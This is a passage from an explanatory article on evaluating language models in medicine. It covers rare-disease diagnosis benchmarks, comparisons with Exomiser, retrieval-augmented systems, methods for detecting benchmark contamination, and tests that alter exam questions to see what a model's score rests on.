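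The effect of rarity looks much smaller within RareBench. The share of ultra-rare diseases is about nine times as high in LIRICAL as in RAMEDIS, but the range of scores for models alone is only 4 to 10 points lower on LIRICAL. One model outside the RAMEDIS range reached 55.0% on 200 RAMEDIS cases, so the gap may be wider.

MAC Medline has about the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench as a whole, yet models alone did far worse on it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that having several cases per disease may be associated with higher scores, but the Phenopacket Store has many cases per disease and low scores. Models may also have done worse on MAC Medline because its case reports date from after 2022, so older models were less likely to have trained on them. The MAC Medline result was the only one of the 19 that the reviewers did not flag for possible leakage.

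The amount of text about a disease may also explain some of the Phenopacket Store's difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues could link only 49% of its diseases to Orphanet, so the 52.8% figure covers only those. The unlinked diseases include recently described ones, about which little has been written, however many people have them. GPT-5.4 scored 10.7% on such diseases and 22.9% on all the Phenopacket Store cases in the same study. Some diseases may lack a link for administrative reasons, but the result is what one would expect if the amount of text matters more than prevalence.

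I think prevalence matters mainly because doctors usually write less about diseases they seldom see. If so, prevalence is only a rough guide. To test this, researchers could run one model on one test and record each disease's prevalence and number of published documents. They could then compare diseases with similar amounts of text but different prevalence, and diseases with similar prevalence but different amounts of text. No published study seems to have done this. Comparing one common disease with one rare disease, as in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, can't separate the two effects.

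### The same patients in ten languages

GPT-4o diagnosed rare diseases about as accurately in eight other languages as in English, although English accounts for about 43% of the pages in Common Crawl and Czech for 1.0%. In *Consistent Performance of GPT-4o in Rare Disease Diagnosis Across Nine Languages*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) gave the model 4,967 Phenopacket Store cases in nine languages between November 2024 and January 2025. Recall@1 was 19.8% in English and 16.9–20.5% in the other eight. For the journal version, *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025), the team added French and found almost the same range. A second model, Meditron3-70B, scored 15.4% in English and 13.4–16.9% in the other languages.

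GPT-4o can therefore apply what it learned from English articles to a prompt in Czech. It won't necessarily do poorly on a disease with little literature in the clinic's own language if there is plenty in English.

But the prompts were lists of HPO terms that experts had translated, and the team told the model to answer in English. Real Czech or Turkish notes, with local abbreviations, would be a harder test. The percentages also leave out prompts for which GPT-4o gave no diagnosis. The ten-language version had 247 of these in Japanese and one in English. Counting them as failures lowers the Japanese score from 16.9% to 16.1%.

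GPT-4o listed the correct disease in its first ten suggestions for 31.2% of the English cases, far more often than models did when Groza and colleagues asked them directly for a diagnosis. The main reason for the difference is probably that Chimirri and colleagues counted a disease's general name as correct, though the prompts and selection of cases also differed.

### Language models against Exomiser

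Genetics laboratories already use Exomiser, a program that compares a patient's HPO terms with stored disease profiles and normally also analyses the patient's DNA. Reese and colleagues ran it without DNA data on 5,213 Phenopacket Store cases and gave the same cases to seven language models.

Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases and in the first ten in 58.5%. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, did so in 23.6% and 36.8%. Medical models did worse than general ones. MedFound-176B scored 0.1%, although *DxDirector* reports 24.0% for it on RareArena. Reese and colleagues could not obtain the version tuned for diagnosis, which may explain some of the difference.

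The comparison favoured Exomiser in one way, because its profiles use the HPO annotations, which share some sources with these cases. Some of the researchers also belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser. But they ran Exomiser without the genetic data it was designed to use. With sequencing data, it ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme.

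Yang and colleagues later found the opposite order on RareBench, where GPT-5 scored 35.3% and RareSeek-R1 39.2%, compared with 23.2% for Exomiser. But Exomiser had the correct disease in its top ten about as often as RareSeek-R1 did (57.5% and 57.7%), so a clinician willing to read ten suggestions would have gained almost nothing by using RareSeek-R1 instead of Exomiser.

On full notes from hospitals outside the training data, GPT-5 scored 57.8% and Exomiser 4.6%. Exomiser can't process notes, so it was given terms that another program had extracted, many of them irrelevant. The team also tested it with only the extracted features that matched the curated profile of the patient's true disease. For patients with more than four such features, its top-five accuracy rose from 13.4% to 42.7%. Selecting features this way requires already knowing the diagnosis, so it wouldn't work in a clinic, but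 the result shows how much Exomiser's accuracy depends on relevant input.

It isn't clear that newer models on their own have caught up with Exomiser on the Phenopacket Store. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% in 2026, slightly below o1-preview's earlier 23.6%. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so the lower score doesn't prove that progress stopped, but these results show no rise like the one in MedQA scores. No published comparison with Exomiser seems to include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

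A hospital can also combine the two kinds of program. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its components when it has DNA data. With that data, it ranked the correct disease first for 69.1% of 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser alone. At a children's hospital in Hunan, the figures were 63.6% and 58.0%, a difference of about nine patients.

### Does retrieval make memory less important?

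Retrieval may make it less important which diseases a model learned about in pretraining. In the meta-analysis, augmented systems had a pooled Recall@1 of 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for models alone. This gap is weaker evidence for retrieval than it appears, because the two groups were evaluated on different tests and two of the eight augmented systems were models fine-tuned on rare-disease data. Four papers did compare a system with and without augmentation on the same benchmark, and reported gains of 4.5 to 36 points.

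In DeepRare, a language model directs several smaller programs that search the web, look for similar patients in a database of solved cases and run older diagnostic tools. The model drafts a list of diseases, looks up each one, and searches again if it finds no support for any of them. On five public datasets, DeepRare raised GPT-4o's average Recall@1 from 26.1% to 54.7%. The gain was similar with DeepSeek-V3.

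Zhao and colleagues also had specialists review 200 cases in which DeepRare's first five suggestions missed the correct disease. In 41% of them, the system weighted the patient's features wrongly, and in 38.5% it picked a disease that closely resembles the right one. Factual errors in reasoning accounted for 2.5%. So once a system has good access to documents, most of its remaining errors may come from poor judgement.

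Nguyen, Gray and colleagues separated the effect of access to documents from that of instructions on how to use them. Their system, liteOdyssey, gives a model tools for searching OMIM, PubMed and other sources, along with a written diagnostic procedure. Clinicians revised the procedure by studying the system's mistakes on 50 cases. The table shows Recall@1 for GPT-5.4 with exact matching.

| What GPT-5.4 had | LIRICAL | Phenopacket Store diseases not linked to Orphanet |
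| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient's features only | 34.3% | 6.0% |
| A better prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% |
| The better prompt and access to sources | 44.9% | 30.7% |
| The full procedure and tools | 55.9% | 60.7% |

A better prompt did not improve GPT-5.4's results on the unlinked diseases, but access to documents improved them a great deal, which suggests that the model could not recall enough about these diseases. With the same procedure and tools, the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 57.2% on the Phenopacket Store, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%, but it was still 18 points behind on LIRICAL.

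These gains may be overstated because the test cases came from published reports. A system that searches PubMed could find the report about the patient it is trying to diagnose. Databases of solved cases raise a similar concern. According to Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, DeepRare scored 39.5% on LIRICAL without its database of 67,795 solved cases and 51.6–56.0% with it. Some of that improvement is legitimate, since doctors also learn from similar patients, but the database must not contain the test patients.

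The same team tried liteOdyssey on the records of 515 patients from the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network, which takes people whose doctors could not diagnose them. GPT-5.3 alone ranked the correct disease first for 16.7% of them, and for 20.4% with an adapted version of the procedure and tools. GPT-5.4 alone had done worse than that on the unlinked Phenopacket Store diseases, yet retrieval and the procedure had added about 50 points there. Two possible reasons for the much smaller gain are that nobody could look these patients up and that they often had atypical symptoms, while databases mostly describe typical ones. Either way, a hospital should not expect the gains from published cases to carry over to its hardest patients.

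Fine-tuning, another remedy, is meant to put the missing knowledge into the model's weights. *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MINT, a method for training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected diagnoses. Nguyen and colleagues report that a small Llama model trained this way scored 47.6% on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on unseen diseases, where a comparison system with retrieval scored 13.8%. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning improved performance on familiar data but often reduced it on patients from elsewhere.

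The meta-analysis gives another example, RareSeek-R1, whose score fell from 68.4% at the hospitals that supplied its training records to 39.2% on RareBench. The drop is probably due mostly to the input, because RareBench provides only phenotypes, and RareSeek-R1 scored 71.9% on full notes from other hospitals. But patients at those hospitals may have had many of the same diseases as the training patients, so this result doesn't rule out MINT's problem. A clinic considering a fine-tuned model should ask the developer which diseases the training cases covered, and test the model separately on diseases they didn't cover.

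## Checking whether the test was in the training data

Models may have trained on MedQA's questions, which have long been public, just as they may have trained on the rare-disease cases in Nguyen and colleagues' meta-analysis. Leakage raises a model's score on a question only if the question was in the training corpus, the model retained it, and the model would otherwise have got it wrong. Most detection methods check just one of these conditions. Some methods require access to the whole corpus, others to the model's internal probabilities, and a few only to its written answers.

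### Searching the corpus

When a training corpus is open, a program can split each test question into runs of eight consecutive words and search the corpus for them. Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma 1.6 this way in 2024 and detected 99.21% of MedQA's test questions, according to Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*.

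This kind of search can pick up much more than copies, so the result does not necessarily mean that almost the whole test had leaked. "Which of the following is the most likely" is eight words long, and many exam questions contain it. If one match of that length is enough, the program would flag a new question that used the phrase. It would also miss a question that a website had paraphrased or translated. And a page can contain a question without its answer.

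A model may be unable to reproduce an answer even when its training corpus contains a real copy of it. OLMo 7B Instruct was trained on Dolma, but it answered fewer than half of the MedQA questions correctly in Jia, Guo and colleagues' test. A model that had memorized the questions with their answers would have done far better.

Gallifant and colleagues also swapped brand and generic drug names in the questions, and models' scores fell. That would make sense if the models had partly learned the original wording, but they may also have seen less text about a drug under one of its names. (The next section covers altered questions.)

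Image tests raise the same difficulty. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, searched 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central for close matches to the images in SLAKE, a public set of questions about scans and X-rays. One image-comparison program found an extremely close match for 19.8% of the images, and a stricter one did so for 4.2%. The team inspected all 20 images that either program had flagged. At most one had a true duplicate. The other 19 matched the same view of a different patient, because frontal chest X-rays look much alike. The models also did not assign noticeably higher probabilities to the right answers for the flagged images than for the rest.

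### Reading the model's probabilities

Anyone who can download a model's weights can see the probability the model assigns to each token. Text from the training data tends to get a higher probability than similar new text. The difference is too small to be reliable for a single question, so researchers pool results from many questions.

LLM Dataset Inference compares a set of questions that may have been in the training data with a set that definitely wasn't. It combines several measures of how predictable each text is to the model, then tests whether the suspect set is more predictable overall. The two sets must otherwise be alike. If the suspect questions are easier or more repetitive, the result can be positive even if they weren't in the training data.

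CoDeC tests for contamination without a comparison set. It measures how well the model predicts a question, then measures again after showing the model another question from the same benchmark. The extra example usually helps when the material is unfamiliar, because it reveals the format and vocabulary, but it adds little when the model already knows the material and can even make its predictions worse. The CoDeC score is the share of questions that the model predicts less well after seeing the example, and a score above 0.8 counts as strong contamination.

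Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested these two methods and a third on models whose training data they knew enough about to check the results. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. Seven of the models were medical, including two versions of MedGemma. LLM Dataset Inference missed the MedQA training questions in all seven, an error that Google's disclosure confirms for the two MedGemma models. The method found the MedMCQA training questions in four of the seven and never wrongly flagged either benchmark's test questions.

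It also wrongly identified the training questions of MMLU and DROP, two general benchmarks, as part of OLMo 2's training data. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen set, and think the training and test questions may differ in difficulty or style. CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to text that a model had trained on and to unseen text from the same source, so a high score could simply mean that the model had trained on similar writing.

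The third method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, has another model write artificial text to serve as the unseen set. When that model had 2,000 documents to learn from, its text was so unlike the real text that a simple classifier could usually tell them apart, and the method was right in 12 of 32 checks. When the model had nearly all the available text, the method was right in 23 of 32. MedQA's test set has fewer than 2,000 questions, so it is probably too small for this method.

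### The control model

Xu and colleagues show that a false alarm can look convincing. They tested four models that can process images, using two methods that compare the models. One method flags a model if many items are far more predictable to it than to the other models. The other checks whether the same 25 items are easiest for two models, on the theory that shared training data would explain the match.

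On SLAKE, both methods flagged CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and LLaVA-OneVision, a general one. The two models had the same 25 easiest items, 42 times the overlap expected by chance. In an earlier draft, the team took this as a sign that both models had trained on the same medical data.

They then added BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical image questions. It had the same 25 easiest items. It also exceeded the first method's threshold, with 19.8% of items far more predictable than for the other models, compared with 19.2% for CheXagent and 19.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. The team withdrew its original interpretation. (SLAKE came out in 2021, so BLIP-2 could conceivably have come across it on the web, but that would hardly explain such a close match with a specialist model.)

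Their explanation takes only a little algebra. Suppose a model's predictability score for item i is

sᵢ = g × eᵢ + b + dᵢ

where eᵢ is how easy the item is for any model, g is how strongly this model's scores respond to easiness, b is a constant, and dᵢ is the extra predictability from having seen the item in training. Subtracting the median score of the other models leaves

(g − g′) × eᵢ + (b − b′) + dᵢ

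where g′ and b′ are the typical values for the others. If g is larger than g′, the easiest items stand out even when every dᵢ is zero. That is roughly what happened on SLAKE, where many answers are a single word such as "yes" or the name of an organ. Two of the original four models had unusually low scores throughout, which made the rest look suspicious. In a simulation with no contamination at all, the first method still flagged 30.7% of one model's items, six times the threshold.

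The control model, BLIP-2, also helped with a test based on question order. A model trained on a benchmark's file may predict the questions better in their published order than in a shuffled one. LLaVA-OneVision tested positive on PathVQA, a set of pathology images, but so did BLIP-2, probably because the file groups questions about the same slide. On a public copy of another set, OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models tested positive and BLIP-2 did not, which Xu and colleagues regard as their best evidence of real exposure.

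Even that result needs some caution, because the team calculated one score per question and shuffled the scores instead of rerunning the models on each new order. A gradual change in difficulty through the file might therefore produce a positive result. BLIP-2's p-value on OmniMedVQA was 1.000, so the published order did worse than practically every shuffle. If order had made no difference, the published order should have ranked somewhere in the middle.

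### Repeating an answer, or finishing a question

Users of most commercial models can't see these probabilities, but they can still study what the model writes. One method, contamination detection via output distribution (CDD), requires control over the temperature (the randomness setting). The evaluator asks the same question many times at a temperature that should produce varied answers, and compares each answer with the one the model gives at temperature zero. If the answers are nearly identical, the model may be reciting memorized text. The question may also be easy for the model, or post-training may have taught it to answer every question in the same style.

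Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, checked 500 difficult questions from ten public sets, including MedQA, for leakage into training data. The estimated share of leaked questions was 25.2% for MedGemma 27B, 11.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.4% for GPT-4o. They couldn't test o3, because the detector they used requires setting the model's temperature and OpenAI doesn't let users do that for o3.

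MedGemma and Llama did noticeably worse on 200 questions that showed no sign of leakage than on the full set, but the quality of their reasoning, scored against steps written by medical experts, barely changed. Leakage may have raised their scores on the full set, or the questions that showed signs of it may have been easier. Even with any help from leakage, MedGemma answered only 38.4% of the full set correctly, while o3 answered 69.2%.

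The Memorization Effects Levenshtein Detector (MELD) needs only the text a model produces. The evaluator gives the model the first half of a question, without the answer options, and asks for the rest. A program then counts how many single-character changes would turn the model's version into the original. If the second half is 200 characters long and the model gets ten of them wrong, the similarity is about 95%. For the cystic fibrosis question from MedQA, the evaluator would stop after the woman's age and mutation and see whether the model's continuation includes the infertile brother.

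In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran MELD on eight medical question sets. OpenAI's models had a median similarity of 20–25%. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B scored much higher, and on MMLU some of their outputs matched more than 95% of the original characters. The team describes the method as having high precision but unknown recall, so a match is strong evidence of memorization, but a model may have memorized a question even if its output doesn't match.

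The precision may also be lower for short questions. When the researchers read the close matches from MedMCQA and MedExQA, they attributed some of them to standard medical terms. Questions in those two sets average about 19 tokens, so the model fills in only nine or ten, compared with more than 80 for MedQA. Shao and colleagues then focused their main comparisons on OpenAI's models because those models had low similarity scores. That choice relies on a negative result, which MELD can't support, since post-training could have made the models less likely to recite text they had memorized.

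Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar test on twelve models, giving each model the first half of each of 180 questions to complete. One version of the prompt named the benchmark and asked for its exact wording, and the other just called the text a medical exam question. A model that had memorized the benchmark should do better when told its name. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100, the completions averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Of the 2,160 completions from each version, only 10 were close to word for word when the prompt included the name, and 4 when it didn't.

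### Rebuilding a question from its answer choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal's main leakage test gives a model only the answer choices and asks it to write the question. This was the third of three settings that they ran in September 2026 on fourteen models from six developers. In the first, the models answered 3,076 ordinary multiple-choice questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of US board-preparation cases. In the second, they answered without seeing the choices. The second and third settings used 2,576 questions because they excluded PubMedQA, whose choices are always yes, no and maybe. The main analysis covers twelve of the models.

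The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether each rebuilt question tested the same knowledge as the original. To check its judgments, they gave it 120 paraphrases of real questions, and it accepted 119. It also rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs.

The strongest models rebuilt about one question in four. They were more accurate on those questions, but their accuracy on the rest was still close to their overall score. The table shows five of the twelve models.

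| Model | Questions rebuilt | Accuracy on rebuilt questions | Accuracy on the others | Rebuilt, choices withheld | Others, choices withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 68.1% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 74.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 70.7% | 57.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 62.3% | 45.5% |
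| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 43.1% | 28.8% |

Across all twelve, accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the rebuilt questions, and 14.5 points higher when the choices were hidden. Models that rebuilt more questions also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.87. Memorization would produce this pattern, but so would general ability, because a better model is better at guessing a question from its choices.

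The answer choices often reveal much of the question. Anyone with medical training could tell from the options in the cystic fibrosis question that it is about vitamin deficiency. To see how often this explains success, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 120 of the accepted questions in two independent runs. In both runs, it rated 107 of them as something a model could work out from the choices and textbook knowledge. It found none in either run that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, though such evidence was less likely because models had been told not to invent patient details. In both runs, it also judged that 10 of the 120 didn't test the original point, so the true rates are probably slightly lower than those in the table.

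A better test of whether memory raised the scores is to compare different models on the same question. If memory helped, models that could rebuild a question should have answered it correctly more often than models that couldn't. But the odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no difference, which is well within chance (p = 0.43). The gap between rebuilt and other questions therefore seems to come from the questions themselves, some of which are easy both to answer and to guess from their choices.

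Mistakes in the answer keys also suggest that the models had not memorized the published answers. None of the twelve models gave the expected answer to 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models agreed on the same alternative. When Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys, it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. A model that had memorized the published answers would have given them even where they were wrong.

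The study is better evidence about the effect of the test's format than about leaks. Without the answer choices, MedGemma 4B and 27B lost 40.0 and 37.6 points, more than any other model, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 23.9. MedGemma's post-training included a lot of practice at choosing between options, which can raise a multiple-choice score even if no test questions leaked.

### How much a leak can add

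If a model has memorized a share m of the questions, and answers the rest with accuracy a, its score is

score = m + (1 − m) × a

Suppose a model has memorized a quarter of the test questions and gets 90% of the rest right. Its score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.90, or 92.5%. The leak has added only 2.5 points, because the model would have got most of the memorized questions right anyway.

A leak inflates a score far more when the model is weak or the test is hard. If the same model could diagnose only 20% of rare-disease cases without having memorized any, memorizing a quarter of the cases would double its score to 40%. This makes the possible leaks in the rare-disease studies more worrying than those in MedQA, even if they involve fewer cases.

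The formula also works in reverse:

a = (score − m) ÷ (1 − m)

If GPT-6.1 Sol had memorized a quarter of MedQA, its score of 96.86% would imply 95.8% on unseen questions, but if it had memorized nine-tenths, the implied score would be only 68.6%. The formula can't show which share is closer to the truth. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results suggest that the effect was small for the models they tested. Treating every question that a model could rebuild as memorized, and dropping them all, would lower Qwen 3.7 Plus's score from 89.6% to 88.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 89.8% to 88.6%. Some of the remaining questions may also have leaked, because a model can fail to rebuild a question that it has seen. Even a gain of one or two points is enough to change the ranking at the top of MedQA.

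### Exams the model is unlikely to have seen

Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by using questions that were never freely available. Cirkel and colleagues obtained 7,485 questions directly from the institute that sets Germany's medical licensing exams. They came from 24 exams held between 2019 and 2024, half taken after the second year of medical school and half after the fifth.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% on the earlier exam and 98.4% on the later one. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% and 97.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.9% and 97.3%. The models had no retrieval or other tools. Students averaged 71% and 75% on the questions without images. The models' scores are at least as high as the best MedQA scores, which is hard to explain if the MedQA scores depend mainly on leaked questions.

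Access to the German questions is restricted, but students practise on licensed copies of old ones, and study websites may carry paraphrases. Cirkel and colleagues therefore looked for signs of leakage in two ways. The first used three models whose training data ended between the spring and autumn exams of 2024. If these models had memorized leaked questions, they should have done worse in the autumn. The table shows how scores on the later exam changed from spring to autumn, with three newer models for comparison.

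| Model | Training data ends | Change from spring to autumn 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss 20B | June 2024 | −1.03 points |
| gpt-oss 120B | June 2024 | −3.35 points |
| Gemma 3 | August 2024 | −2.80 points |
| GPT-5.4 | After both exams | −3.76 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | After both exams | −2.62 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | After both exams | −2.26 points |

Either exam could have been in the training data of the three newer models, and their scores fell by about as much, so the autumn exam was probably just harder. Without this comparison, the drop for gpt-oss 120B might have looked like a sign that the earlier exam was in its training data. The 95% confidence interval for that drop (−7.24 to +0.14) only just included zero.

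The check could still have missed a small leak, because the intervals are several points wide. It also compares an exam held in March and April with training data that ended in June or August, which left little time for copies to spread online. The check would not detect leaks from the 2019 exams.

The second check was whether models did better on older exams, whose questions have had longer to spread. Most of the correlations between date and score were small, and some were positive while others were negative. The largest, −0.59 for GPT-5.4 on the earlier exam, is in the direction that leakage would produce. But GPT-5.4 scored at least 98.9% on all twelve of those exams, so an exam's age can't have added much more than a percentage point to the score.

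Public archives offer far more questions but no such protection. The 326,100 questions in *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, come almost entirely from Chinese exams, practice materials and archives that anyone can find. Their official origin suggests that the questions are good, but anyone collecting training data had access to the same pages.

A hospital can also write new questions, ideally about patients it has seen since the model's training cutoff. It has to keep them private, because a question a doctor types into an ordinary chatbot account may end up in the next model's training data. New questions may be harder or easier than old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself prove that the model had seen the old ones. The German study dealt with this by including models that could have seen both exams. A hospital could do the same, or have its own doctors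 answer both sets.

For public benchmarks, Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend releasing new questions on a fixed schedule and reporting a separate score for questions that appeared after a model's training cutoff. They also suggest rewriting any question that several models can reconstruct from its answer choices.

### Acting on a positive or negative result

If a detector gives a positive result, the evaluator should first run it on another model that is very unlikely to have trained on the test. If that model also tests positive, as BLIP-2 did, the result reflects the questions more than anyone's training data. If it tests negative, the buyer has good reason to suspect that the first model was exposed to the test, but still doesn't know whether exposure raised its score. The evaluator can learn more by rescoring the first model without the suspect questions, or by testing it on new questions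 of similar difficulty. Until then, a buyer should ignore small differences between models on that benchmark.

A developer's statement that it found no contamination means little without evidence that its method can detect a known case of training on a similar test. LLM Dataset Inference, for example, would not have flagged any of the seven medical models for training on MedQA questions. If the developer searched its own corpus, the buyer should ask how long a match had to be to count and whether the search could find paraphrases.

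High scores on restricted or newly written questions are better evidence because they don't depend on a detector. The German results make it unlikely that leaked questions explain most of the leading models' performance on written medical exams. They don't show the same for rare-disease diagnosis, where scores are much lower and a leak could raise them far more. To judge a model's rare-disease diagnosis, a buyer should ask for results on unpublished cases, or on case reports published after the model's training cutoff, with web search switched off.

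## Changing the questions to see what a score rests on

Even if a question never leaked, a model can also get it right without the knowledge the question is meant to test. Evaluators can look for this by editing the questions. In the cystic fibrosis question from MedQA, for example, the model's answer should stay the same if an evaluator reorders the four options or makes the woman 28 instead of 27. If the evaluator deletes the mutation, the bronchitis and the infertile brother, nothing points to cystic fibrosis, and the model should do no better than guess or reply that it can't tell. If the evaluator rewrites the history to describe a malnourished heavy drinker, the answer should change to confusion with paralysed eye muscles, which a lack of vitamin B1 can cause.

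Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic drug names, which shouldn't change a model's answers, while most of the other published tests remove or replace something that should affect the answer.

### Taking the image away

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research edited multiple-choice questions that come with a medical image. They first deleted the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from JAMA, another medical journal. (These figures are from the 2025 preprint. Nature Medicine published a later version in June 2026.) Clinicians who rated the two sets judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text, so the smaller drop isn't necessarily a fault in the model. But a hospital that wants a model to read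 scans would learn little from its JAMA score.

The team then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Some had little more text than "What is the diagnosis?" Each question had five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | With image | No image | No image, options reordered | No image, all wrong options replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
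| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

The last column helps explain how four of the models beat chance without the image. The team replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions, and GPT-5's accuracy fell with each replacement to exactly 20%. So the original wrong options had been helping it. Question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which makes an option that has something in common with several others a good guess. GPT-5 may also have memorized some answers, because many of these questions are online. Seeing the same five diagnoses together might be enough for it to recall the answer, and replacing four of them would remove that cue. The experiment can't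 separate these two explanations.

With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%, because unrelated diagnoses are easy to rule out. An evaluator can therefore make a model look much better or worse on the same images by changing only the wrong answers.

The no-image score is also a better baseline than 20% for judging how much the model got from the image. The calculation is the same as for leaked questions, with the image in place of memory. If the image lets the model work out a share v of the questions, and it guesses the rest with accuracy g, then

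v = (score − g) ÷ (1 − g)

GPT-5's score of 66.3% would mean that it answered 58% of the questions correctly from the image if it guessed the rest at random, but only 46% if those guesses were right 37.7% of the time.

The reordering result is much weaker evidence. Gu and colleagues take the drop in no-image scores as a sign that models depend on answer position. But GPT-5's drop of 5.7 points is only 10 questions out of 175. When the team reordered the options with the image present, GPT-5 answered 8 more questions correctly, which they attribute partly to random variation. The same variation could explain most of the drop.

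GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often declined to choose an option when the image was missing, although the prompt asked for nothing else. It seems to have refused selectively, since its score fell by only a point when the images were deleted from the JAMA questions, where the text was usually enough. A cautious clinician would do the same, but every refusal counts as an error in an accuracy score.

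The team also tried replacing one wrong option with "Unknown". Without the image, "Unknown" would have been a sensible choice, but GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 45.7%. The paper describes a gain for every model, although its results show o3 falling from 37.7% to 34.3%. A guesser that never picks "Unknown" has four options left instead of five, so its chance of being right rises from 20% to 25%. The gains are about as large as one would expect if the models ignored the new option.

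### Swapping the image

In another test, Gu and colleagues kept the text and options of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The team concludes that the models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting the images.

The result can also be read more favourably. If GPT-5 had ignored the new images and kept its old answers, it would have scored close to zero, because the answers it used to get right were now wrong. It followed the new image about half the time, even though its habit of guessing from the options, which had helped before, now worked against it. The team acknowledges that the new images may also have been harder to read. A journal chooses quiz images that show a disease clearly, and a substitute may be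 less typical. Without scores from doctors on the swapped images, nobody can tell how much of the 32-point drop came from the models and how much from harder images. With only 40 questions, the 51.7% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

### An organ that does not exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) removes medical knowledge from the test by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from it. The test has 488 questions in English, with French translations.

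The models tested, most of them from 2023 and 2024, were not given the textbooks, and no document in their training data could have described the organ. A model with no other clues to the answers should have scored 25% by guessing, but the models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered 100 of the questions each scored 27% and said they had mostly guessed.

Later, the team gave DeepSeek-V3 only the answer options. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% on the full questions, so nearly half of its margin over chance came from the options alone. The length of the options did not explain its choices. In its written explanations, it sometimes applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones, and sometimes made up facts about the organ. It also reasoned about how people write exams, as when it picked an option that looked like "the most 'constructed' correct answer".

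A high score on this test can't reflect knowledge of the Glianorex, but some of it may reflect legitimate medical reasoning. A doctor who reads about a new autoimmune disease would also expect it to behave like the known ones. A bigger problem is that language models wrote both the right and wrong answers, and may have left traces that other language models can detect and people can't. Griot and colleagues argue that such bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given how badly the physicians did. But physicians would also do badly if only models could detect the cues. Exam boards, which train people to write convincing wrong answers, probably leave fewer cues than GPT-4 Turbo did.

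If models could also guess 64% of the MedQA answers they didn't know, the formula implies that a model scoring 96.9% would still have to know about 91% of the answers, compared with 96% if it could only guess blindly. A model scoring 75% would have to know only 31%, compared with 67%. These are extreme cases, because 64% is almost certainly too high a guessing rate for MedQA. Still, a buyer should be more suspicious of a middling multiple-choice score than of a very high one.

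Two small medical models built on Mistral 7B did better than Mistral itself on the English questions about the Glianorex, though not on the French ones. Their developers had trained them partly or entirely on medical exam questions. Because the Glianorex is fictional, the gain in English looks more like the result of exam technique than of medical knowledge.

### Removing the right answer

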